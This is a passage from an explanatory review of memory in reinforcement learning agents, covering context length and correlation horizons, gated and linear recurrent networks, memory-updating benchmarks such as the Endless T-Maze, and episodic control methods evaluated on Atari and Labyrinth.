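An agent could also combine the memories, for example by using a held observation as the cue for recall. In their second paper, Zilli and Hasselmo conclude that episodic memory is the most flexible of the systems they studied, followed by working memory. Fixed factual associations add nothing, because two states that look alike retrieve the same facts. The ranking depends on an ideal record with unlimited capacity, which real stores lack.

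Zilli and Hasselmo stress that their method applies to single decisions, since a long task may need different memories at different points. The method also requires complete knowledge of the task, so it is useful to designers and experimenters but of little use to the agent itself.

### Having the information and learning to use it

The matrices show whether the necessary information is available, but an agent still has to learn what to hold and when to recall. Dagar, Alexandre and Rougier (2021), in *Deciphering the contributions of episodic and working memories*, tested this with simulated agents that could store and recall as well as move, and that learned all of these actions from reward. On the alternation task, agents without memory did worse than chance. Agents with one working-memory slot learned to store their location after each turn and keep it until the next choice. Some remembered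 only one of the two turns and treated anything else in the slot as a sign of the other.

The agents then faced a maze with several pairs of arms, only one of which was open at a time, and had to alternate separately within each pair. With two pairs, an agent with one working-memory slot might do slightly better than chance, but learning deteriorated quickly as the number of pairs grew. Agents that also had episodic recall learned the task by retrieving their last visit to the current pair. Dagar and colleagues note that extra working-memory slots might also work, but the number of combinations to learn would grow exponentially. If each slot can hold any of nine things, four slots have 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations.

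Even an agent with the right memory may learn slowly. *Spatial preferences account for inter-animal variability during the continual learning* compares rats with an RL agent on a more complicated alternation maze. The agent remembered its last choice perfectly and could perform every version of the task well, but it learned far more slowly than the average rat, even with its settings tuned to maximize reward. Something besides memory evidently helped the rats, and the title suggests it was their preferences for particular places.

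### Measuring how far back the information lies

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, classify memory by distance. They compare two numbers. The context length K is the number of recent steps that an agent can process directly. For a transformer, a network that reads a stretch of recent input all at once, K is the length of that stretch. The correlation horizon ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how far an informative event lies from the decision that depends on it:

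ξ = tᵣ − tₑ − Δt + 1

Here tᵣ is the step when the agent decides, tₑ is the step when the event starts, and Δt is the event's duration, which is 0 if it occupies a single step. Memory is short-term if ξ is at most K and long-term otherwise. A 15-step delay can therefore require short-term memory from one agent and long-term memory from another, depending on K.

The main example is a T-maze in which the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and, at the far end, must turn the way the signal indicated. If the signal appears at step 0 and the junction comes at step 14, then ξ = 14 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 15. An agent with K = 15 can still see the signal when it decides which way to turn, but an agent with K = 14 no longer can.

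In the T-maze, a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns 0, so an agent that has lost the signal and must guess earns 0.5 on average. Cherepanov and colleagues varied both the context length K and the correlation horizon ξ for two transformer agents, in this maze and in two tasks that required the agent to reproduce earlier observations. The agents did well when the horizon fitted within the context, but performance dropped sharply when it didn't. A high score on a memory task is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports both K and ξ.

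*Divide-and-Remember* (2026) applies much the same rule to robots that learn by imitation. A robot has a memory problem only if it needs more history than fits in its context to reproduce an expert's actions.

### How variable corridors hide a missing memory

Many benchmarks vary the horizon from one run to the next, which can make an agent's memory look better than it is. Cherepanov and colleagues showed this with MiniGrid-Memory, where an agent sees an object in a small room, walks down a corridor, and must turn towards the matching object at the end. They used a transformer agent with a context length (K) of either 22 or 14 steps.

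The agent with K = 14 failed when every corridor was 21 steps long, which fixed the horizon at 22. The same agent had a high success rate when the lengths varied so that horizons ranged from 7 to 22. In the shorter corridors the object was still within its context, which made the agent appear to have long-term memory. If the 16 possible horizons were equally common, an agent with the same context but no long-term memory would have the object in context half the time and could guess correctly in half of the remaining runs, for a success rate of 75 per cent.

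To test only long-term memory, an experimenter must therefore set K below the shortest horizon in the task. In one version of Memory Maze, a navigation benchmark, the horizons run from 28 to 1,000 steps. An agent with K of 27 or less can't solve any part of it with short-term memory. With K between 28 and 999, the score reflects both kinds of memory, and with K of 1,000 or more, it reflects only short-term memory.

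In another experiment, Cherepanov and colleagues trained two agents on recorded T-maze runs, one with a transformer and the other with an LSTM (a common gated recurrent network), and tested them on corridors of different lengths. The transformer succeeded only in corridors no longer than those in its training, whereas the LSTM could carry the signal through much longer ones. But the LSTM was harder to train on long corridors. With training corridors of 300 steps, it succeeded 87 per cent of the time and the transformer 100 per cent. At 600 and 900 steps, the LSTM's performance collapsed while the transformer's stayed high.

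Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has long-term memory, at least where it trains reliably, and that the transformer doesn't. These results still favour the transformer when a designer knows the longest delay an agent will face and can provide a context that covers it.

### Cue and distance are separate questions

The same task can require different kinds of memory under the two approaches. In the T-maze, the agent only has to hold one signal, so Zilli and Hasselmo's working memory would solve it however long the corridor is. But Cherepanov and colleagues would call the necessary memory long-term once the corridor is longer than the agent's context.

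Cued alternation shows the opposite pattern. Each trial in the simplified version takes three steps, so if the current signal last appeared n trials ago, the horizon is 3n + 1. A context of 13 steps reaches back four trials and contains the answer on 15 out of 16 decisions. Under Cherepanov and colleagues' definitions, those decisions need only short-term memory. But the agent must still find the latest trial with the matching signal, which is what Zilli and Hasselmo's episodic memory does. A designer who knew only the horizon might choose a long enough context but overlook the need to search it.

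How far back an agent must remember also differs from how much it must store. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) describes a reaching task in which the agent sees the goal only at the first step. An agent that keeps a continuous stretch of recent history must store everything back to that step, but one that can choose what to keep needs a memory of length two, because it can retain the goal and discard almost everything since.

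Some tasks require an agent to combine many past observations. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a task's demands by the smallest set of past moments an agent needs to predict the next observation and reward. In a task where the agent must repeat what it saw four steps ago, that set contains the moment four steps back and the present one. In a pendulum task where the agent sees the speed of the swing but not the position, the set contains every past moment, because the agent has to work out the position by adding up earlier speeds. A recurrent state suits the pendulum task because it can keep a running total without storing each speed, while recalling one well-chosen moment would hardly help.

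Wang and colleagues also built tasks in which each observation depended on a chosen number of earlier ones. As that number rose, several kinds of memory network learned less well. In tasks where only the rewards were delayed, the best action still depended on the current observation alone, so the agent had to learn to ignore the past, and networks with memory did no better than a network without it.

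### One mechanism, several names

Researchers use conflicting names for these memories. Faulkner and colleagues use an LSTM to model working memory because such networks struggle to keep information over long periods. Under Cherepanov and colleagues' definitions, an LSTM is a long-term mechanism because it reads one step at a time (K = 1), and even a memory of the previous step has a horizon of 2. *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories* also calls an LSTM's ability to keep information active "working memory", but only for convenience. In classic theories, working memory is a buffer separate from the parts that process new input, and the paper's model has no such buffer.

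| Mechanism | Faulkner and colleagues' label | Label under Cherepanov and colleagues' definitions |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM state | Working memory | Long-term |
| Transformer context | Hybrid of working and episodic memory | Short-term |
| Store wiped after each RL episode | Episodic memory | Long-term for events older than K |
| Memory carried into later RL episodes | Not in their agent | Procedural |

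The labels conflict because they describe different things. Faulkner and colleagues name a component after the human memory it resembles, while Cherepanov and colleagues consider only whether information comes from outside the agent's context. Their scheme therefore puts an LSTM and an external store in the same category, although the LSTM overwrites one fixed-size state and the store keeps separate entries that the agent can search. Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't yet cover working or episodic memory and suggest adding them.

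Their use of "procedural" is the most likely to mislead. In psychology, procedural memory is for skills, such as riding a bicycle, while declarative memory is for facts and events that a person can consciously recall. Cherepanov and colleagues instead call memory declarative if the agent uses it within one RL episode in one environment, and procedural if it carries over to other RL episodes or environments. This rule suits research on agents that become quicker at learning new tasks, because what they carry over is mostly skill. But if the delivery robot starts a new RL episode each morning and recalls exactly where it saw a charging point yesterday, this memory would count as procedural under the rule. A lasting record of one particular event is much closer to what Tulving meant by episodic memory.

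## How is working memory built into an agent?

An agent's working memory needs a place to store information and a rule for updating it. The storage is easy to provide, but the rule is harder because the agent doesn't initially know which observations will matter later. In the 1-2-AX task, for example, the agent must replace the stored letter at every step while keeping the digit, and it must learn to do this from rewards alone.

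### Gating as a learned action

Neuroscientists also had difficulty explaining how the brain chooses what to hold in memory. They had long thought that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds information in mind, but their models often left the choice of what to hold to an unexplained controller. In *Making working memory work*, O'Reilly and Frank (2006) tried to replace this controller with a learned mechanism. In their model, the prefrontal cortex has several memory slots, and the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures that help to select movements, open and close a gate on each slot. Updating a slot is then an action like any other, and dopamine signals can train it. An earlier model by Braver and Cohen had a single slot that took in new information whenever dopamine surged, so it couldn't keep one item, such as a digit, while replacing another, such as a letter.

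O'Reilly and Frank's model combined several kinds of learning, which makes it hard to see what reward alone contributes. Todd, Niv and Cohen (2008), in *Learning to use Working Memory in Partially Observable Environments through Dopaminergic Reinforcement*, reduced it to RL. Their agent's internal state s consists of the current observation and the contents of its slots. At each step one component chooses a movement. A separate component for each slot chooses whether to keep the slot's contents or replace them with the current observation. The agent also learns an estimate V of how much reward will follow each internal state, and every component learns from the same prediction error:

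δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next internal state. A positive error makes the agent more likely to repeat its recent movements and memory choices when it returns to the same internal states.

The agent may store the digit several steps before using it to earn a reward, so it needs a way to credit earlier choices. Each choice leaves an eligibility trace, which is multiplied by γλ at each step, and the error adjusts each choice in proportion to its remaining trace. Todd and colleagues set γ to 0.94. If λ is 0.9, a choice made four steps ago receives about half the adjustment of the latest one, and a choice made eight steps ago receives about a quarter. If λ is 0, only the latest choice is adjusted.

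The agent learned the 1-2-AX task perfectly with two slots and an intermediate λ, in training runs of 20 million steps, and it learned faster when λ was fairly high. With λ = 0 it ended up barely better than the best possible agent without memory, and with λ = 1 it did even worse. Learning is slow because keeping the digit increases reward only if the agent responds to it correctly, but the agent can learn the correct response only while the digit is in memory. If a slot keeps or replaces its contents with equal probability at each step, an observation survives ten more steps about once in a thousand attempts.

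People seem to have a similar limit. Cleeremans and McClelland had volunteers respond to a stream of letters that mostly followed hidden rules. Even after 60,000 steps of practice, the volunteers had learned dependencies spanning two or three letters but not four. Todd and colleagues' agent showed the same pattern with two slots, and a third made no difference. An extra slot makes it more likely that the useful letter is still in memory, but it also multiplies the combinations the agent must learn about, as Dagar and colleagues noted for their maze.

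Todd and colleagues therefore suggest that human working memory is small because people could not learn to use a larger one. This would give designers a reason to keep an agent's memory small, but it depends on the simulated agent learning about every combination of memory contents separately. A neural network can treat similar contents alike, so extra capacity need not slow learning as much. The simulations also ran for 1 to 10 million steps, far longer than any volunteer practised.

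### Gates inside a recurrent network

Most RL agents use softer gates inside a recurrent network. A plain recurrent network calculates its new state h from the current observation o and the previous state:

hₜ = tanh(W oₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

W, U and b contain learned weights, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The network rewrites its whole state at every step, so it preserves a piece of information only if its weights copy it into the new state.

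The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds two gates, z and r. Each is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per entry of the state, and the network calculates both from the current observation and the previous state. It then prepares new content n and mixes it with the old state:

nₜ = tanh(W oₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ nₜ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The reset gate r controls how much the old state influences the new content, and the update gate z controls how much of the old state the new content replaces. Suppose one entry of the old state is 0.8, which stands for "turn left", and the new content for that entry is −0.6. Setting z = 0.01 gives 0.79, which keeps the instruction, while z = 0.95 gives −0.53, which overwrites it.

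A memory slot in Todd and colleagues' agent either keeps all of its contents or replaces all of them. A GRU can mix old and new contents in any proportion, which makes it much easier to train. A small change in a gate produces a small change in the outcome, so the training procedure can calculate which way to adjust the gate's weights instead of relying on the agent to find the right choice by trial and error.

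The LSTM, the older and more elaborate design, keeps a separate cell state c and has separate gates for erasing and writing:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ nₜ

In an LSTM, the forget gate f sets how much of the old contents remain, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network can read. Unlike a GRU, which always erases as much as it writes, an LSTM can erase without writing, or add new content while keeping the old.

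### Why long delays are hard to learn

The training procedure for a recurrent network works backwards from an outcome to calculate how much each earlier state contributed to it. The influence of a state from 100 steps ago is a product of 100 factors, one for each step. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and the learning signal is too weak to teach the network to store the cue (the vanishing gradient problem). If every factor is 1.1, the product is nearly 14,000, and training becomes unstable (the exploding gradient problem). Gates help because a nearly closed gate keeps the factor close to 1. In a GRU with z = 0.01, the direct path from one state to the next has a factor of 0.99.

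Another remedy is to build the network so that the factors can't drift. In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026) use a unitary matrix, which rotates the state without changing its length. They replaced the GRU in a standard agent with it and tested the result on seven tasks, including a T-maze with a 75-step corridor. In the best cases, such as the survival game Craftax, the agents earned two to three times as much reward as the baselines. But the original unitary design has no explicit way to forget, so later researchers have added gates to it.

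Working backwards through a long run also takes a lot of computer memory, since it requires storing every intermediate state. Designers often use truncated backpropagation instead, which cuts the run into segments and carries the state from one segment to the next, but stops the learning signal at each boundary. If the cue appears in one segment and the decision comes in the next, the learning signal from the decision can't reach back to train the network to store the cue. The network may still carry the cue across, but only because of something it learned within single segments or because its weights happen to preserve it.

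Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, measured how blocking the learning signal between summaries affects an agent that condenses its past into a short summary every 32 steps. The agent watched 104 cards from four categories and had to report how many of a given category had appeared so far. Its accuracy was 98.9 per cent when the learning signal passed back through every summary, 91.4 per cent when the signal stopped at each boundary, and 68.0 per cent with no summary. With the signal stopped, the agent therefore kept about three-quarters of the benefit of summaries, even though it was never trained on how their content affected later decisions.

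### Linear recurrence

A linear recurrent unit removes both the gates and the tanh:

hₜ = Λ hₜ₋₁ + B oₜ

Λ is a diagonal matrix, so each entry of the state has its own factor λ and evolves independently of the others. If we ignore B, an entry holds a fading sum of everything the agent has observed:

hₜ = oₜ + λoₜ₋₁ + λ²oₜ₋₂ + …

With λ = 0.99, an observation keeps 37 per cent of its original strength after 100 steps and under 1 per cent after 500. Raising λ to 0.998 preserves 37 per cent after 500 steps. Later layers can amplify a faint trace as long as newer observations haven't obscured it. The factors are usually complex numbers, which make an entry rotate in the complex plane as it fades.

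Linear units are popular mainly because they train quickly. A GRU must process a run one step at a time, but linear steps can be combined in a way that lets a computer process many of them in parallel. The drawback is that the basic linear unit can't adjust how fast it forgets. Its factors stay the same whatever the agent observes, so an important cue fades as fast as an irrelevant one that entered the same way. Some newer designs let the factors depend on the input.

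### Why a linear memory can be enough

The ideal memory for a partially observable task is a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. To update it, the agent shifts the probabilities according to how the world changes, multiplies them by the likelihood of the new observation, and rescales them to sum to one. This calculation isn't linear, so it was somewhat puzzling that linear units worked well. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

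Suppose a robot switches between rooms A and B at every step and has a sensor that identifies the right room 90 per cent of the time. Both rooms are equally likely at first. If the sensor reads "A", the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of A, and their natural logarithm is about 2.2. When the robot changes rooms, the same 2.2 counts in favour of B. If the sensor then reads "B", the robot adds another 2.2 to get 4.4, which corresponds to a 98.8 per cent probability that it is in B. A linear unit can perform each update exactly, because the update only swaps the rooms and adds a number.

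This works because the robot's movements are perfectly predictable. If it sometimes stays where it is, the probability of being in B becomes a sum of two possibilities, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't break up into separate terms. For worlds that are nearly predictable, Zhao and colleagues constructed a linear memory that gradually discounts old evidence:

wₖ = (1 − δ)P wₖ₋₁ + δ log(likelihood of the new observation)

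Here w is the memory, P carries out the expected change of state, and δ is the rate of forgetting. Let ε measure how likely the state is to depart from that expected change at each step. Zhao and colleagues proved that this memory's long-run error rate in identifying the hidden state approaches zero as ε does, as long as the states can eventually be distinguished from the observations and δ shrinks more slowly than ε. With the right δ, the error rate shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε), as it does for the best nonlinear memory. In a two-state simulation, one good setting was δ = 0.7/log(1/ε), or about 0.15 for ε = 0.01. A δ of ε² was far too small, because the memory kept old evidence long after the state had changed.

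If the hidden state changes completely at random, no memory helps to identify it, because past observations contain no information about the present. Linear memory is therefore no worse for this purpose than any other kind. The theory also explains linear memory well in predictable worlds, but it gives no guarantee for moderately random ones, where the past is still informative and the exact update is far from linear.

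The proof also shows only that a good linear memory exists, and an agent still has to find it. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a game where an agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and observes only which of four beacons seems strongest. An agent whose linear memory they had built from full knowledge of the game soon earned high returns. A version that learned its memory from scratch did less well, and a standard linear layer needed 256 entries instead of 12 to match that version. The game also requires P to change with the agent's action, and a unit with fixed factors can't change P by itself.

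### Freezing the recurrent weights

If a fixed set of fading traces already contains much of the past, an agent may need to learn only how to read them. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested this by giving the recurrent part of an agent fixed random weights. They trained the rest of the agent, including the layer that feeds observations in and the layers that interpret the state. In the GRU agent, they trained only about 30 per cent of the weights in one version and 43 per cent in another.

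Their purest memory test shows the agent a single bit at the first step, then only zeros until it must report the bit. After 10 million training steps, the trained linear unit recalled the bit perfectly at delays of up to 512 steps, the frozen one up to 256, and both GRUs up to 128. This test suits a frozen memory because no new information arrives during the delay to interfere with the bit.

The other tests put more varied demands on memory. POPGym is a collection of games and control problems with hidden information, and POPGym Arcade presents similar games as images. In the robot tasks, the agent must move a simulated body with either its positions or its velocities hidden.

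| Test | Linear, trained | Linear, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest perfect recall (steps) | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| POPGym, 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Simulated robots, 7 settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| POPGym Arcade, 4 games | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

An agent with no memory averaged about zero on POPGym, so the frozen networks clearly provided useful memory. But the frozen linear unit's small lead comes from a single setting, in which the agent must keep recalling the first card it saw. Neither unit did well there, with the frozen one scoring −0.18 and the trained one −0.50. Without that setting, the trained unit leads by 0.515 to 0.501. Freezing the GRU also led to some large losses that the averages don't show. On the hardest version of a pole-balancing task, its return fell from 1.00 to 0.70. The trained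 and frozen networks also used different learning rates, so freezing may not account for all of the differences between them.

Learning to read the memory made a larger difference than these small gaps. When Wang, He and Jin also froze the layers that mix the contents of the state after each recurrent unit, the linear agent's average on POPGym fell from 0.464 to 0.392 and the GRU agent's from 0.386 to 0.341.

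Wang, He and Jin report that in a 2023 study by Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj, agents with frozen recurrent networks, including GRUs, failed three tasks that involved counting or accumulating evidence. Wang, He and Jin don't establish why their own agents did better, but they used a different learning algorithm and had trained layers around the frozen core. They also have little evidence on counting. They left POPGym's standard counting task out of the comparison because of bugs in its software, and on the image version the frozen and trained agents had similar but erratic scores. A designer can reasonably use a frozen linear unit as a first attempt that takes little compute, but should test it on counting before relying on it.

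### Replacing old information

Holding a bit through a silent delay tests whether an agent can retain information, but working memory also requires replacing information that is out of date. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested this second ability in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* with the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors that each end in a junction. A new cue at the start of each corridor indicates which way to turn at the next junction, and the previous cue no longer matters. A run succeeds only if every turn is correct, so an agent that guesses succeeds half the time with one corridor, one time in eight with three, and about one time in a thousand with ten.

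The table compares an LSTM with three newer designs. GTrXL is a transformer that keeps a cache of its earlier internal states. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces that fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) stores a matrix and learns which of its entries to strengthen or weaken at each step. The table gives success rates when all corridors were ten steps long and when their lengths varied at random from one to ten.

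| Corridor length | Number of corridors | LSTM | GTrXL | SHM | FFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Fixed | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Fixed | 5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Fixed | 10 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Random | 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Random | 3 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Random | 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Random | 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

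FFM was at least as good as the LSTM in most of the fixed corridors, but its performance fell sharply when the lengths varied. One likely reason is that in fixed corridors the latest cue is always the same age when the agent reaches the junction, so the agent can learn to read whatever arrived ten steps ago without deleting anything. When the lengths vary, it must find the latest cue whatever its age, and the simplest way is to let each new cue replace the old one. Wang, He and Jin's linear units succeeded on a similar fixed-delay problem, the medium version of a game in which the agent repeats what it saw a set number of steps earlier. The trained unit scored the maximum of 1.00 and the frozen one scored 0.98.

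The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. Shchendrigin and colleagues say that each figure averages ten training runs, but they give the LSTM's 0.69 a standard error of 0.31. Ten scores between 0 and 1 can't produce a standard error that large, so either there were fewer runs or the 0.31 is something other than a standard error. The LSTM's advantage in random corridors is far too big for this discrepancy to matter.

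Color-Cubes is a harder test of updating. The agent must find a cube of a given colour on a 5 × 5 grid, three times in a row, with a new target colour each time. It sees the cubes' colours only at certain moments, and cubes other than the target sometimes jump elsewhere while the agent is moving. When a cube jumps in the medium version, the agent sees the new positions and colours. In the extreme version it sees only the positions, so it must work out which cube has moved. Every agent scored zero on both versions.

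The agents may have scored zero because they failed to update their memory, or because they never learned to search the grid and pick up three cubes in a row. Even on a trivial version with one cube and nothing to update, the LSTM succeeded only 52 per cent of the time, while the three newer designs all scored 100 per cent. Testing an agent with perfect access to the cubes' colours and positions would show how much of the difficulty comes from memory.

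### Does learned forgetting explain the ranking?

Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did best because it learns when to forget. FFM's traces fade by a more rigid rule, and in their view SHM has no explicit way to forget. They tested this by comparing the LSTM with a GRU and a plain recurrent network without gates. The plain network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU handled changes in the number of corridors and some changes in their length, but the LSTM handled changes in length best.

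The comparison supports gates in general more than forgetting in particular. Gates also keep the learning signal from vanishing, so a network without them may fail because it never learns to store the cue. The GRU also learns to forget, since its update gate erases old content, so its disadvantage must come from something else, perhaps from having to erase and write by the same amount. Shchendrigin and colleagues ran this comparison only in fixed corridors, where FFM succeeded without gates, and not in the random corridors where the LSTM stood out.

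The other agents fit the explanation poorly. GTrXL did no better than guessing in a single corridor, where there is nothing to forget. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute this to its instability when rewards are rare, which is plausible because it solved the trivial version of Color-Cubes, where feedback is frequent. SHM also fell short in some single corridors. Whether SHM lacks forgetting is also disputed, since Wang, Xue and colleagues describe it as adjusting each update to erase what the agent no longer needs.

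Learned forgetting remains a reasonable explanation for why the LSTM outperformed FFM in random corridors, where both could hold a single cue but only the LSTM could keep replacing it. A proper test would be to fix the LSTM's forget gate at a constant value and see whether it still succeeds there.

### Memories with a fixed budget

A recurrent state takes up the same space however long the agent runs. Some agents instead keep every past step, or add a new summary at regular intervals, so their memory grows without limit, which becomes a problem for a robot that operates all day. Recurrent Summary Memory, the agent that Wang, Xue and colleagues used for their card-counting test, also has a fixed memory size but more structure than a GRU. It is a transformer that can look back directly at up to 32 recent steps and carries a summary of everything earlier in four vectors of 256 numbers each.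 When the 32 places are full, it writes a new summary from the old one and the recent steps, then clears the recent steps.

Wang, Xue and colleagues trained agents on tasks of at most 500 steps, then ran some of them for 4,000 steps without further training. In one task the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door, so it should remember where they are. In another it finds its way through a maze. The table shows how each agent did when the room or maze stayed the same and when new ones kept appearing. The scores for an unchanged room or maze are the number of doors or maze goals reached in the last 500 steps. The scores for new rooms are averages per 500-step room, and those for new mazes come from the fourth and last maze.

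| Agent | Memory per agent | Same room | Same maze | New rooms | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent summary | 250 KB | 46.0 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 23.0 |
| GRU | 3 KB | 40.6 | 19.1 | 1.6 | 16.1 |
| Transformer with full history | 24.6 MB | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Recent steps only, no summary | 250 KB | 2.9 | 19.2 | 1.9 | 17.9 |

Within the original 500 steps, the summary agent, the GRU and the full-history transformer found similar numbers of doors, between 27 and 30. After that, the full-history transformer's performance deteriorated, partly because it hadn't been trained on such long histories. The GRU's performance deteriorated much less than the transformer's, and it used about an eightieth of the summary agent's storage. The mazes mostly required memory of only recent steps, and there the agent without a summary did at least as well as the GRU.

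The agent used its summary. When the experimenters replaced it with one from a different room, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in that room. The size of the summary hardly mattered in this task. With one to sixteen vectors, the agent found 45 or 46 doors in the last 500 steps.

Performance depended on whether a new summary replaced the old one. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained a second version that added each new summary to the existing one. It did about as well as the original in the unchanging room, but its score fell to 5.0 in the unchanging maze and to 0.4 by the fourth new maze. Its summaries had grown to tens of times the size of the original version's. Clearing its memory before each attempt at the maze prevented the decline, so the accumulated contents caused it. Because the two versions differ only in how they write to memory, this comparison is clearer evidence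 that an agent must discard old information than the ranking in the Endless T-Maze.

Replacement alone doesn't make an agent good at updating. In new rooms the summary agent found 9.4 doors per 500 steps, compared with 29.1 in its first 500 steps, when its memory started empty. Wiping its summary whenever the room changed would probably have about tripled its performance. The agent received no signal that the room had changed, and it recovered in only about a third of the new rooms. It had also trained only on tasks in which the room stayed the same, so it never needed to learn to detect an outdated summary.

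## How do agents use stored outcomes to choose actions and explore?

A recurrent state helps an agent keep track of its current run, but the agent still needs a great deal of practice to learn which actions earn reward. A store of past outcomes can reduce the practice needed. In episodic control, the agent looks up what followed its actions in similar past situations and repeats the action that worked best. Designers also use records of past situations to encourage exploration, by giving the agent extra reward for reaching somewhere new.

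### A third way to choose

Lengyel and Dayan (2007), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, proposed episodic control as an alternative to planning and habit. A planner learns how the world responds to its actions and searches ahead through possible action sequences. They used "habit" to mean choosing actions from slowly learned estimates of reward, as the value learner did in the key-pressing task. Collins later proposed a different kind of habit, which ignores reward.

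A perfect planner makes the best use of limited experience, but the number of paths it must consider grows quickly as it looks further ahead. If each state offers four actions and each action can lead to three new states, looking two steps ahead means considering 144 paths. A planner with limited working memory has to approximate the search, which introduces errors. These errors do the most harm early in learning, when the planner has seen so little that its value estimates for different actions are close and a small error can reverse their order.

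Lengyel and Dayan simulated an episodic agent in randomly generated decision trees. The agent stored a sequence of states and actions whenever the final reward was larger than it would have expected. When it reached a state from a stored sequence, it followed that sequence again, choosing the one with the highest reward if several were available. With little experience, the agent outperformed a planner that made errors. Its advantage lasted longer when each state could lead to four others instead of two. But further experience barely improved the agent, and its final performance was poor.

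How long the episodic agent outperforms the planner depends on the size of the planner's errors, which Lengyel and Dayan set by hand. They left habit out of the comparison because earlier work had found that it does even worse than planning when experience is scarce. The simulations therefore support episodic control for problems where searching ahead takes a lot of computation, and only early in learning.

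### Storing the best return

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the idea into an agent that could play video games. "Model-free" means that the agent doesn't learn to predict how the world will respond. It keeps a table with an entry for each action it has tried in each state. At the end of a run, it works backwards to calculate the return R that followed each action, and updates the entry:

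Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), R)

If there is no entry yet, the agent stores R. In a familiar state, it takes the action with the highest entry, so a single good run can change its behaviour immediately. In a new state, it finds the k most similar states in which it tried each action and averages their entries. Suppose k = 3, the nearest entries for "left" are 9, 4 and 2, and those for "right" are all 6. The averages are 5 and 6, so the agent goes right.

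Storing whole screens for comparison would take too much space, so the agent multiplies the pixels by a fixed random matrix to get 64 numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between screens. On five Atari games, the agent initially learned faster than several neural-network agents, including the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return for each action from the screen. Some of these agents later overtook it on two of the games, Q\*bert and River Raid.

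Atari games suit this method unusually well. Their only randomness was in which of thirty starting positions the agent got, and between 10 and 60 per cent of its state-action pairs exactly matched ones already in its table. Blundell and colleagues therefore also tested it in Labyrinth, a three-dimensional environment where fewer than 0.1 per cent matched. In a level with apples to collect and lemons to avoid, the episodic agent took fewer than 3 million frames to reach a score that A3C, a network-based agent, needed over 40 million to match. In a maze with an apple at one of four ends and lemons at the rest, A3C never averaged above zero, while the episodic agent reached a positive score after 20 to 30 million frames. But A3C overtook the episodic agent on the easiest level, which had only apples.

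### Learning which situations are similar

A random matrix gives no extra weight to the few pixels that might matter most, such as those showing an approaching missile. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) replaced the matrix with a neural network that learns to turn each screen into a useful key. The agent has a separate key-value store for each action, with room for 500,000 entries. It estimates an action's value from the 50 nearest entries, weighted by inverse distance as in the delivery robot's lookup.

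The agent also doesn't wait until the end of a run to find out what an action was worth. It adds up the next N rewards, then uses its store to estimate the rest:

Q_N = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N + γᴺ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state N steps later, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Pritzel and colleagues used N = 100. For a shorter example with N = 3 and γ = 0.9, suppose the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the best action in s′ has an estimated value of 5. The new estimate is 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 5, or about 4.5.

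If the key is already in the store, the agent moves the old value towards Q_N, using the same update rule as the value learner in the key-pressing task. The learning rate α can be high, so values change quickly. The network that produces the keys learns much more slowly, which keeps old keys usable.

Pritzel and colleagues compared the agents on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores as percentages, where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. Prioritised replay is a version of DQN that trains more often on the experiences it predicted worst.

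| Frames | Hours of play | Neural episodic control | Model-free episodic control | Prioritised replay | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 16.7 | 12.8 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| 4 million | 19 | 36.0 | 26.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 million | 46 | 54.6 | 45.4 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| 40 million | 185 | 83.3 | 61.9 | 89.0 | 52.7 |

Neural episodic control compares less well on mean scores. Three of the five network-based agents had passed it by 20 million frames, and all five had by 40 million.

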